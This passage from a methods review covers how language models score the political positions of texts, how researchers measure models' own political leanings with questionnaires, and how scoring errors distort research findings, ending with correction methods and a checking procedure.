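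Whether such differences are improvements depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The model's scores also correlated at 0.94 with a scale built from political activists' comparisons of senators, and predicted that scale better than DW-NOMINATE did, so they seem to reflect senators' reputations at least as much as their votes.

A scale for gun control provides a better test for memorisation. It helped predict which Republican senators voted for a gun safety law in 2022, even when the analysis also included DW-NOMINATE, and the vote took place after the model's training data ended. The analysis covered only 45 Republicans, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still suggests that paired comparisons can measure positions on single issues that have too few votes to build a scale. Wu reports that Napolio later used the same approach to compare federal agencies, and that the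 scores correlated highly with existing measures.

### Direct scores, weighted scores and pairs compared

Senator studies can't settle which method is best, because they differ in too many other ways. Licht and colleagues compared the methods on the same texts, using three sets of US political data:

- 334 survey answers about immigration, rated for how much fear or worry they express
- 935 television adverts from the 2008 Senate campaigns, rated for negativity
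- 3,499 statements from committee hearings in the House of Representatives, rated for grandstanding as opposed to fact-finding

All of these are matters of degree, as political positions are, though none is a left-right position. In earlier studies, online workers had compared pairs of the texts. Licht and colleagues computed Bradley-Terry scores from the workers' choices to use as the benchmark. They set aside 100 texts from each dataset for testing.

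The researchers used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (7B, 32B and 72B), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model either scored texts from 1 to 9 or compared them in pairs, with either no worked examples or five random ones. The researchers judged order by rank correlation and distances by root mean squared error on a range from 0 to 1.

They conclude that paired comparisons beat unweighted direct scores, which show heaping. Their main comparison includes only weighted direct scores, so it doesn't show how large this advantage is. Weighted scores with five examples matched or beat paired comparisons in rank correlation. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples and for DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Licht and colleagues trained on the workers' choices. Each cell shows the rank correlation, then the root mean squared error.

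| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative adverts | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, pairs | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Qwen 72B, weighted scores | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| DeBERTa, 500 training pairs | 0.79 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 training pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.16 |

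The advantage of weighted scores over paired comparisons was largest for small models. On grandstanding, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.61 with weighted scores and 0.36 with paired comparisons. Comparing two texts may be harder for a small model than scoring one.

Qwen 72B's pairs, however, had smaller errors in distance than its weighted scores for two of the three datasets. The benchmark may favour pairs, since it also consists of Bradley-Terry scores and probably spaces the texts in a similar way. Even so, the rank correlations don't show that weighted scores are better for measuring distances.

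Worked examples also affected order and distances differently. For grandstanding, five examples evidently helped Llama 3.1 8B order the statements, raising the rank correlation of its weighted scores from 0.57 to 0.61, but made it space them less well, raising its error from 0.16 to 0.39.

People tend to do better when comparing pairs of texts than when rating each text directly, but the models did not once their scores were weighted. This may be because a person's standards drift over a long session, while a model given each text in a fresh prompt has no earlier ratings to drift from.

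The benchmark also contained errors. Licht and colleagues selected 60 pairs of immigration answers on whose order Qwen 72B's scores and the benchmark disagreed most. Four people, including two co-authors of the study, judged the pairs without knowing which method had produced which order. The majority preferred the model's order on 41 pairs and the benchmark's on one. These were extreme cases, but they suggest that the correlations in the table somewhat understate how good the best scores are.

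### When a small trained model wins

Licht and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) DeBERTa, a model with roughly a hundredth as many parameters as Qwen 72B, on the workers' pairs. DeBERTa reads one text at a time and produces a number. For each training pair, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two texts' numbers into the probability of the worker's actual choice, and training raises that probability. The trained model scores new texts individually, so the researcher needs no further pairs.

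With 500 training pairs, DeBERTa ranked the grandstanding statements about as well as the best large model. With 2,000, it was ahead on grandstanding and slightly ahead on fear of immigration. It did not overtake the best large model on adverts, even with all 6,760 pairs. Its errors in distance shrank more slowly than its ranking improved, and for grandstanding they matched the best prompted result only after it had trained on all 32,308 pairs.

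Licht and colleagues also trained DeBERTa to reproduce the benchmark scores directly, and it needed more data to do as well as it did when trained on pairs. More pairs did not help every model. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of 0.86 on the immigration answers with 500 pairs and 0.83 with all 2,729.

Workers in the original study of the adverts earned six cents per comparison, according to Ornstein and colleagues, so 2,000 pairs would cost $120. That is a small expense for a project with a million texts, but the trained model measures only one concept and may be less accurate on other kinds of text or on texts from other countries.

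### Reading positions from a model's internal activity

Some researchers do not use the model's written answer. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians. They recorded the activations, which are the numbers that a model's internal components compute as it processes text. They fitted a simple formula that predicted DW-NOMINATE scores from the activations for half of the politicians and tested it on the other half.

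The predictions had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with DW-NOMINATE. Giving every member of a party the same score would produce a rank correlation of 0.87 if the two parties were equally large and didn't overlap. The correlations therefore don't show that the method can tell members of the same party apart.

Without further training, the formula also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with analysts' ratings, so it captured more than memorised scores of politicians. Shifting the models' activations along the direction the formula identified made their essays more liberal or more conservative.

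*LLM-Measure* (2024) scores texts from a model's internal state after the model processes the last token. Such methods require a model whose activations the researcher can record. For now, weighted scores are easier to obtain, and better evidence supports their use for scoring political texts.

### Choosing a method

If only the order of the texts matters and the answer probabilities are available, probability-weighted scores with a few worked examples are a good default. They cost no more than ordinary direct scores. Paired comparisons are better suited to a small set of names or short texts, or to separating texts that tie under direct scoring. A researcher can combine the two methods by scoring every text directly and then comparing only those with similar scores.

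No method can be trusted to measure the distances between positions without a check against human scores. Paired comparisons had smaller errors on two of the three datasets, but the benchmark was also made from paired comparisons. They also cannot show which side of the centre a text is on unless the study includes some texts whose positions are already known.

When a closed model hides its probabilities, the researcher can average several runs at a temperature of 1 or compare texts in pairs, which requires only the model's choices. With only a few dozen human labels, it is better to use a handful as examples in the prompt and keep the rest for checking the scores. Training a small model becomes worthwhile at around 2,000 labelled pairs, if the researcher has many texts to score on the same dimension.

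## Scores for a model's own political position

Some researchers measure a language model's own politics by having it answer a political questionnaire and converting its answers into a numerical position. A common choice is the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The respondent agrees or disagrees with each statement, strongly or not, and receives a score from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

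### From answers to coordinates

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the test to five models. Each possible answer has a weight. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. The researchers added up the weights and converted the sums:

economic score = sum of economic weights ÷ 8 + 0.38

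social score = sum of social weights ÷ 19.5 + 2.41

GPT-4o's economic weights in English added up to −48.5 on average, which gives a score of −5.68. A change of 8 in the sum moves the score by one point, so a few different answers can noticeably change a model's score.

A model can also be scored with a voting-advice test, which helps voters find the party closest to their views. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes one that compares the model's answers on 38 German policy statements with the parties' own published positions and gives a level of agreement with each party. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, prefer such tests because they don't depend on a questionnaire's author to decide which answers are left-wing.

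The Political Compass test has no neutral answer, so a model without any preference still has to agree or disagree, and it gets coordinates like any other respondent.

### Is there a position to measure?

A researcher who scores a party can check the score against expert ratings or votes. No comparable check exists for a language model, because the only evidence of its politics is what it writes in response to prompts.

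Comparisons with people can make the numbers easier to interpret. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, told 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as if they were members of the US House of Representatives. They also had the models decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, then placed the models on the same scales as legislators, justices and voters. The results show which people a model's answers resemble, but not whether the placement is accurate, since the votes are also answers to a prompt.

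Researchers also disagree about whether a model has a stable position. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses. Political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from votes in much the same way. But models lack the reputations and party ties that push legislators towards consistency. The researchers therefore describe a model as having a "family of conditional response distributions", which vary with its role and instructions, instead of one underlying ideology.

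Ceron and colleagues distinguish a political bias from a political worldview. A model has a bias if it reliably favours a policy however the researcher phrases the question. To have a worldview, it must also take consistent positions across policies.

### Early tests with reworded and negated statements

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and others, 2024) showed that a model's Political Compass scores could change when researchers paraphrased the prompt slightly or changed the restrictions on how the model could answer. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* as a reason to doubt results from a single prompt.

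Ceron and colleagues tested more kinds of changes to the prompt in the same year. They took 239 statements from voting-advice tests in seven European countries and added three paraphrases, a negated version and an opposite version of each, for a total of 1,434 statements. They also varied the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the labels, and collected 30 responses to every prompt. They counted a statement as reliable for a model only if the model passed all the tests.

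Negating a statement can reveal that a model agrees with nearly everything, which paraphrasing would miss. Such a model would agree with "The state should raise fuel taxes" and any paraphrase of it, but it would also agree that the state should not raise them. Testing a statement against its opposite is less clear-cut, because someone who wants fuel taxes to stay the same can coherently reject both raising and lowering them.

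Reliability rose with size among the models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones agreed more with left-leaning parties overall. They supported environmental protection and the welfare state, but also right-wing positions on law and order, and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. By the researchers' definition, these models had biases but not a full worldview. The results describe only the statements that passed the reliability tests, so they don't cover a model's position on the rest.

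All the models in these results had gone through instruction tuning. Ceron and colleagues also tested the base models, which had not been tuned this way, and got no reliable answers. Instruction tuning may therefore create much of the consistency that later studies found. It can also change a model's position. Sakhawat and colleagues used answer probabilities to score two versions of Llama 3 70B, and the economic score was −0.49 for the base model and −4.24 for the tuned one.

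### When the order of the answers matters

If a model answers "yes" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", it may favour the word "yes" or the answer that comes first. Huang (2026) separates these explanations by independently varying the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. The paper reports that models often give incoherent answers to paired questions.

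Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, chose issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The model places itself on a five-point scale between two stances, so it can't support both at once. The stances have no natural order, so a model with a settled view should favour the same one whichever comes first. Models rarely chose the neutral option and were often incoherent. When they did take a stance, their choices were remarkably similar.

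In contrast, Aldahoul and colleagues found that most of their models gave largely the same answers after the options were shuffled. Only the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, was a clear exception. The choice of issues may explain the difference. Votes in Congress often follow party lines, which a model can learn from its training text, but party lines are little help with questions that divide members within each party.

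### An audit of 26 models

The strongest evidence for stability comes from Sakhawat and colleagues. They gave 26 models, available by late 2025, the Political Compass and two similar questionnaires ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models had average scores that were economically left and libertarian. The table shows six of the models, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in brackets.

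| Model | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.54 (0.71) | −7.79 (0.73) |
| GPT-5 | −5.39 (0.30) | −6.07 (0.13) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.62 (0.00) | −5.51 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o | −2.81 (0.30) | −4.90 (0.32) |
| Command R | −1.42 (0.66) | 0.58 (0.78) |
| Grok 4 | −0.44 (0.39) | −5.81 (0.28) |

A second test used the questionnaires with seven models and ten different introductions. In an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variation on the economic axis and 94.8% on the social axis. The introductions accounted for about half a percent on each.

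These percentages depend on how far apart the models are. One of the seven, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored +3.0 on the economic scale, which is on the right, while the others scored between −2.5 and −6.3. Without Grok, the models' share calculated from the published averages and standard deviations is still about 96%. Each model's economic scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 across the introductions, and some of that was random because each model answered each version just once.

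However, the ten introductions were very similar. One was "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" and another was "State your opinion on the following proposition:". The political statements and answer options never changed. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the statements fixed because rewording a standard questionnaire could change what it measures. That is a reasonable choice, but it means their result shows only that minor changes to the introduction hardly matter. It doesn't contradict the earlier findings on paraphrased and negated statements.

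### English, Spanish and French

Levy Yeyati and colleagues changed the language of the whole questionnaire, using the official translations. They ran it four times per language at a temperature of 0.5 and sent each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each cell shows the economic score, then the social score.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
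| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 / −3.87 | −3.53 / −3.23 | −0.87 / 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 / −5.28 | −5.75 / −6.74 | −6.62 / −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 / −6.09 | −5.81 / −6.67 | −7.43 / −6.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 / −6.03 | −6.28 / −6.44 | −5.96 / −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 / −5.35 | −6.59 / −6.55 | −6.18 / −7.39 |

Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. For example, the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other on the economic axis in English.

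Random variation doesn't explain the larger shifts. GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.8 points further right in French than in English, while the standard deviation of a language shift across the four runs never exceeded 1.1.

A poor translation could shift a model's score just as a change of language could, so the researchers repeated the test with new machine translations. The new Spanish translation worded 55 of the 62 statements differently from the official one. Of the 13 shifts that had been robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few particular statements, 12 remained robust and kept their direction. Some smaller shifts were less reliable. Qwen's economic score was 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official translations, but 1.1 points further right with the new ones.

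Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a contrary result. Weeber and others gave six models voting-advice statements in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences between the languages. Only these six of 15 models had passed a robustness check, which may have removed the models most sensitive to language.

### Stable directions and unstable coordinates

All 15 economic scores in the language table are left of centre, though they vary widely. Scores can vary and still stay on the same side of centre if their average is far enough from zero. Suppose a model's economic score averages −5 across many prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 2,000 will be right of centre. But if a second model averages −6 with the same spread, and the two vary independently, comparing one score from each will put the models in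 the wrong order about 32% of the time.

When a model's average score is close to zero, the direction of its score in any one run is also less certain. Grok 4 has an average of −0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.39, so by the same calculation it would score right of centre in about one run out of eight.

A model's coordinate can vary widely between studies. GPT-4o's economic score in English, for example, was −5.7 in the three-language study but −2.8 in the audit of 26 models, a gap almost ten times the standard deviation over the audit's ten runs. The two studies used different prompts and temperatures, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers, reported a score of −1.9. All three studies put GPT-4o on the left, but a reader could think it moderate or firmly left-wing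 depending on which study they found.

The direction of a model's measured political leaning can change with the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Swiss political questions. On a voting-advice test, their answers most closely matched those of the Social Democrats and the Greens. On actual referendum proposals, their answers more closely matched the positions of centre and centre-right parties, and two models voted no regardless of a proposal's political direction. The paper suggests that models may endorse progressive principles without supporting specific policies once the prompt includes trade-offs and counterarguments.

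In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) added arguments to 19 economic statements from the Political Compass and let the models answer in their own words. Models that leaned left overall took the right-wing side on 27.6% of the statements, and 52% of their positions changed in response to an argument. This instability differs from sensitivity to wording, since a person who changes their mind after hearing an argument isn't an unreliable respondent.

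A single score can also look moderate when a model holds strong positions that cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on some topics and to the right of strong Republicans on others.

### What an average over prompts describes

Researchers who score a party manifesto with several prompt wordings can average out the differences as errors, because the manifesto stays the same. When they score a model's own politics, the differences may be part of what they want to measure. GPT-3.5's economic scores in three languages average −3.3, but its scores in English and French were not close to that. The average weights the three languages equally, and different weights would give a different number.

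GPT-4o's score of −1.9 is also an average, taken over a neutral prompt and five prompts that assigned the model an Argentine political identity, such as Peronist or libertarian. It is a valid summary of those six prompts, but calling it GPT-4o's position would require a reason to weight these identities equally and leave out all others.

One possible argument for a score is that its prompts represent how people use the model. *IssueBench* (2025) takes this approach, using realistic requests for writing help on 212 issues. All eight models tested, which were current in late 2024, had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 issues and was consistently positive or negative on 111 of those. This is good evidence that models have stable tendencies in ordinary use. However, GPT-4o mini tended to stay neutral or ambivalent on the politically contested issues,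 which are the most relevant to a left-right score.

A model's political score may not predict what it does in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors. With only 26 models, the test could have missed a modest link, but a left-leaning questionnaire score alone does not show that a model will place other people's texts too far to the left or right.

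## What score errors do to research findings and how to check for them

Researchers usually use position scores to answer other questions, such as whether a party has moved, whether its moderates vote differently from its other members, or whether speeches in one country are more right-wing than in another. Errors in the scores carry over into these results, and a high correlation with a benchmark does little to prevent this.

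### How the gap between parties hides weak scores

Suppose two equally large parties have average true positions of 25 and 75. Within each party, members' positions have a standard deviation of 8, and a model scores every member with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between scores and true positions is:

correlation = √(true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance))

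Across all members, the true variance is 25² + 8² = 689, because each party's average is 25 points from the overall average and true positions within each party have a standard deviation of 8 points. The error variance is 8² = 64, so the correlation between scores and true positions is √(689 ÷ 753), or 0.96. Within one party, the true variance is only 64, and the correlation falls to √(64 ÷ 128), or 0.71.

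| Scores | Correlation, all members | Correlation within a party |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of 4 points | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Random error of 8 points | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Random error of 16 points | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Every member gets the party average | 0.95 | none |

A researcher could produce the scores in the last row without reading any speeches, yet their overall correlation is almost the same as that of scores with an 8-point error. An 8-point error puts a quarter of same-party pairs in the wrong order, but fewer than one in 1,000 pairs from different parties.

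The within-party correlation excludes the gap between the parties and can be far lower than the overall correlation, as it was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores of Democratic tweets. But it is also less precise, because each party has few members. With 50 members, an observed correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.82.

### What random error does to a regression

In the same invented legislature, suppose that members vote against their leaders 4 percentage points more often for every 10 points they are further to the right. Party makes no difference apart from this. A researcher who estimates the relationship from the model's scores gets a smaller number:

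estimated slope = true slope × reliability of the scores

Across all members, the reliability is 689 ÷ 753, or 0.92, so the estimate is 3.7 percentage points instead of 4. If the researcher adds party to the regression, as most would, the slope depends only on differences within parties. The reliability within parties is 0.5, so the estimate drops to 2 points.

The missing effect then shows up as an effect of party. The parties are 50 points apart, so their members' rebellion rates differ by 20 percentage points. The reduced slope accounts for only 10 of these, and the other 10 appear as a difference between members of the two parties who hold the same position. Random error alone has produced the false finding that one party's members are more rebellious than equally right-wing members of the other.

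Random error does less damage when the scores are the outcome being explained, because it makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't bias it. In this example, a researcher comparing groups within a party would need about twice as many members to make up for the lost precision.

The slope formula assumes that errors are unrelated to true positions. A model that pulls scores towards the middle violates this assumption and can make a slope too large. If it scores texts with true positions of 20 and 80 as 35 and 65, the scores cover half the true distance, and the estimated slope doubles.

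### Errors that differ between groups

An error that shifts every score by the same amount cancels out when a researcher compares two groups, but an error that is larger for one group than for the other changes the measured difference between them, as these invented cases show.

| Groups compared | True averages | Model's average error | Average scores | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
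| Party A and party B | 48 and 52 | +5 and −5 | 53 and 47 | The order reverses |
| German and Polish speeches | 50 and 50 | 0 and +6 | 50 and 56 | A false difference appears |
| Speeches from 2015 and 2025 | 60 and 54 | 0 and +6 | 60 and 60 | A real shift disappears |

Scoring more texts makes the false difference more convincing. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, a 6-point gap is about twice its standard error with 100 speeches per language and 21 times with 10,000.

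Such errors can arise when a model reacts to something that is more common in one group's texts. In the baseball study by Hong and colleagues, for example, most of the comments that GPT-4.1 scored far too low described problems. Opposition politicians presumably describe problems more often than members of the government do, so a similar error in political scoring would affect the two sides differently.

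A model might also infer a politician's view on one issue from their party or from other opinions in the text. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, tested for this while validating GABRIEL, a software package that has OpenAI's models rate and classify texts. They had a model write 1,000 campaign speeches for British Labour politicians that did not mention the environment, then added environmental passages. The average pro-environment rating was 2.2 without the passages and 93.5 with them, while the left-wing rating hardly changed. In a second test, they removed the environmental content from reports on local business regulation in US counties. Ratings for strict environmental rules fell by 81%, and much of the remainder came from passages they had failed to remove.

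These results are reassuring about texts that don't mention an issue. A vague sentence about "responsible growth" would be a harder test, because the model could interpret it based on the party. The results may also depend on the model and the task, since GPT-4o did infer positions from general ideology when it summarised manifestos for Benoit and his colleagues.

### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

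The largest test of how these errors affect research findings used category labels rather than scores. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including the ideology of tweets and the economic position of sentences in British manifestos. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

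| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds the difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and hypotheses where they don't. GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of the 18 models. Even when it found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

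Random labels rarely produced a false difference, but GPT-4o's labels did so about a quarter of the time. This suggests that many of its errors differed between the groups being compared. Some of the mismatches are less serious than they sound, because a result counts as wrong even if the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04. False positives reached almost 70% in such borderline cases, but the risk remained considerable further from the significance threshold.

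Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. (F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of texts deserving a label that receive it.) Agreement among the human coders did not predict the risk.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose models and prompts before the analysis and report the results from every combination they try.

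The kind of prompt, such as detailed or brief, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the analysis could explain, so no kind of prompt was reliably safer. Changing the prompt could still change a given result.

Evidence on numerical ratings is more favourable. Asirvatham and colleagues had a language model rate 300 excerpts from State of the Union speeches on ten attributes, using 100 rewritten versions of a standard prompt. The versions ranged from a terse instruction to several hundred words of mock-Shakespearean English. The ratings from these versions correlated with those from the standard prompt at an average of 0.93 for support for the welfare state and 0.76 for isolationism. However, a correlation does not show whether a prompt raised or lowered every score by the same amount. The correlations may also be lower for texts from one party, which are harder to tell apart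 than excerpts from many presidents and periods.

Later studies reached conclusions similar to those of Baumann and colleagues. Hong and colleagues describe one by Yang and others, which compared models across 14 published studies. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The choice of model often changed the estimated effects and sometimes changed whether they were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Carlson and others, which found that the prompt, model and temperature can each alter research conclusions.

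Baumann and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. But among the models they tested, the benefit of size levelled off. The risk was 37% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32% for the one with 70 billion.

### Two validations with the same median accuracy

Two studies give researchers conflicting advice about checking a model's labels against human ones. Asirvatham and colleagues compared labels from OpenAI's models with human labels on 1,141 yes-or-no tasks from more than 300 public datasets. They concluded that the models are generally indistinguishable from human raters and that extensive manual validation is unnecessary in many cases. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching tested GPT-4 on 27 yes-or-no tasks from recently published social science articles. They concluded in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires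 Validation* (2023) that researchers must validate every new task.

The median accuracy was 0.85 in both studies, for GPT-5 in the first and GPT-4 in the second. The studies disagree largely because accuracy can be high even when precision and recall are low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 speeches are populist, and a model finds 50 of them but wrongly labels another 75 speeches as populist. It labels 875 speeches correctly, an accuracy of 0.875, but its precision is only 50 ÷ 125, or 0.40, and its recall is 0.50.

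Pangakis and colleagues found that precision, recall or both were below 0.5 on nine of the 27 tasks. On those tasks, the model missed more than half of the relevant texts, or most of the texts it selected were wrong, or both. Results also varied between tasks on the same texts. In one dataset, F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another.

The GABRIEL results have a similar spread. GPT-5's median F1 was 0.82, but it scored below 0.68 on a quarter of the tasks. On the worst tenth of tasks, the leading models' accuracy was around 0.5 or lower, which is no better than guessing if the two answers are equally common. A high median is good evidence that a new task will probably go well, but a researcher can't tell from it whether a particular task is one of the exceptions.

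The claim about human raters also rests on far fewer than 1,000 tasks, since Asirvatham and colleagues could compare GPT-5 with individual people on only 23 variables: the formality of sentences, the politeness of online messages and 21 features of countries' political systems. GPT-5 matched the consensus better than a typical individual did on 13 variables, worse on three and about equally well on seven. This is impressive, but outperforming a typical individual is easier than outperforming the average of several people.

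Both studies tried to rule out the possibility that the models had memorised the labels. Pangakis and colleagues used only data that were not openly available. Asirvatham and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about as accurate on datasets posted after its training data ended as on earlier ones (0.81 in both cases). OpenAI funded their study, and two of the three authors worked there during the research.

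The case for validating scores is stronger than the case against, mainly because validation takes little work compared with the harm of publishing a false result. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) also recommends a human-labelled sample for each new task, after finding that models did poorly on many tasks. It suggests that models are better at simple summarising tasks than at nuanced ones that require cultural context. Placing members of one party on a scale is closer to the nuanced kind.

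### Correcting estimates with a human-scored sample

A random sample of texts with human scores can do more than show how accurate the model is. It can also remove the model's average error from an estimate:

corrected average = average model score for all texts + average of (human score − model score) in the sample

Suppose a model scores 10,000 speeches at 56 on average. People score a random sample of 200 and place them 6 points further left than the model did, so the corrected average is 50. The uncertainty has two parts:

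variance ≈ variance of model scores ÷ number of texts + variance of (human score − model score) ÷ sample size

If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is √(400 ÷ 10,000 + 100 ÷ 200), or 0.73. With the 200 human scores alone, it would be 20 ÷ √200, or 1.41. To reach 0.73 without the model, people would have to score about 740 speeches.

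If human and model scores have the same spread, this formula gives a more precise estimate than human scores alone only when the two correlate above about 0.5. A correlation of 0.9 across a parliament greatly reduces the amount of human scoring needed, while a correlation of 0.3 within a party makes the estimate less precise than using the human scores alone.

This formula is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference and of design-based supervised learning. The second method gives every text a corrected score before the analysis:

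corrected score = model score + (human score − model score) ÷ probability of selection

Texts outside the sample keep their model scores. For each text in the sample, the researcher divides the model's error by the text's chance of selection and subtracts the result from the model score. With 200 of 10,000 speeches in the sample, that chance is 0.02, so a speech that the model scored at 60 and people scored at 52 gets 60 − 8 ÷ 0.02 = −340. The number is meaningless for that speech, but each sampled speech represents 50 speeches, so the model's errors don't bias averages of the corrected scores or regressions that use them as the outcome. This holds whatever form the errors take, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and none of these chances is zero.

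Corrected scores don't solve the problem of a shrunken slope when position is the explanatory variable, because they are noisier than the original scores. The researcher can correct the slope itself:

corrected slope = model-based slope for all texts + (human-based slope − model-based slope) in the sample

Suppose the model's scores give a slope of 0.20 for all members, while in the sample the human scores give 0.41 and the model's give 0.21. The difference in the sample is 0.20, and adding it to the slope for all members gives a corrected slope of 0.40.

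To compare groups, a researcher needs human scores for enough texts from each group. In the example of German and Polish speeches, the researcher could use 100 human scores per language to detect the 6-point error and reduce the false difference to about zero. With 5,000 speeches per language and the same standard deviations as above, the corrected difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the researcher could rule out a large difference between the languages, but not one of 2 points.

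These methods replace the model's errors with those of the human raters. If the raters share a bias, the corrected estimate has it too, and random error in their scores still shrinks a slope. Averaging several raters' scores, or using expert scores, is therefore worth the extra expense. At the price Le Mens and Gallego paid, about 20 ratings for each of 200 tweets would cost roughly £360.

Correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the intended 5%, while simply mixing human and model labels left them at 30% or more. But the two corrections missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the simple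 mixture. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model carried an overall risk of wrong conclusions of about 20%, which was lower than for any method that used a model.

Position scores that agree closely with human scores may benefit more from correction than these yes-or-no labels do. A researcher can check this by calculating both standard errors from the sample before choosing a method.

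### A checking procedure

Most checks need only a pilot sample of about 300 texts, with enough from every party, language and period in the study.

| Check | What the researcher does | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Runs the same prompt five times at the planned temperature | Run-to-run variation |
| Several wordings | Tries three to five prompts that ask the same question | Wording variation |
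| Second scale | Asks for −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 100, then converts both to a common range | Scale sensitivity |
| Second model | Scores the texts with a model from another company | Errors peculiar to one model |
| Within-group agreement | Compares scores with human ones separately for each party, language and period | Weak measurement hidden by party gaps, and errors that differ between groups |
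| Histogram | Plots the individual scores for each group | Heaping, and clusters that suggest an ambiguous question |
| Share of "NA" | Counts missing scores in each group | Averages that leave out more texts from one group than from another |
| Saved model version | Records the version and date, and rescores 50 fixed texts after any change | Shifts caused by a model update |

The first four checks take about 11 scores per text, or 3,300 in all, which costs a few cents with a cheap model. Repeated scoring also helps find difficult texts. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6. It gave the same label every time for 85% of the texts, and was 19 percentage points more accurate on these than on the rest. Researchers can send the texts with inconsistent labels to human coders.

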